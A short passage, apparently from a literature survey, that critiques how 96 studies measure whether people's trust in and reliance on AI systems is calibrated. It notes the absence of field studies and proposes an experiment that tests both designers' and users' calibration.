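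Eighteen of the papers measured how far people's reliance departed from an ideal amount. This comparison doesn't measure trust, but it can distinguish too much reliance from too little if the researchers calculated the ideal correctly.

Some researchers ask users to judge whether their trust matches the system's performance, without measuring that performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* takes this approach. The answers show whether users think their trust matches the system's performance, but not whether they are right.

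None of the 96 papers in the survey reported a field study, and most set or varied the system's capabilities instead of measuring them. These papers are better evidence of how people respond to accurate information than of what happens when a designer has to guess how reliable a system is. A more realistic experiment would test the calibration of both designers and users by giving designers a limited test record, letting them decide what to tell users, and measuring how well those users handle new cases.
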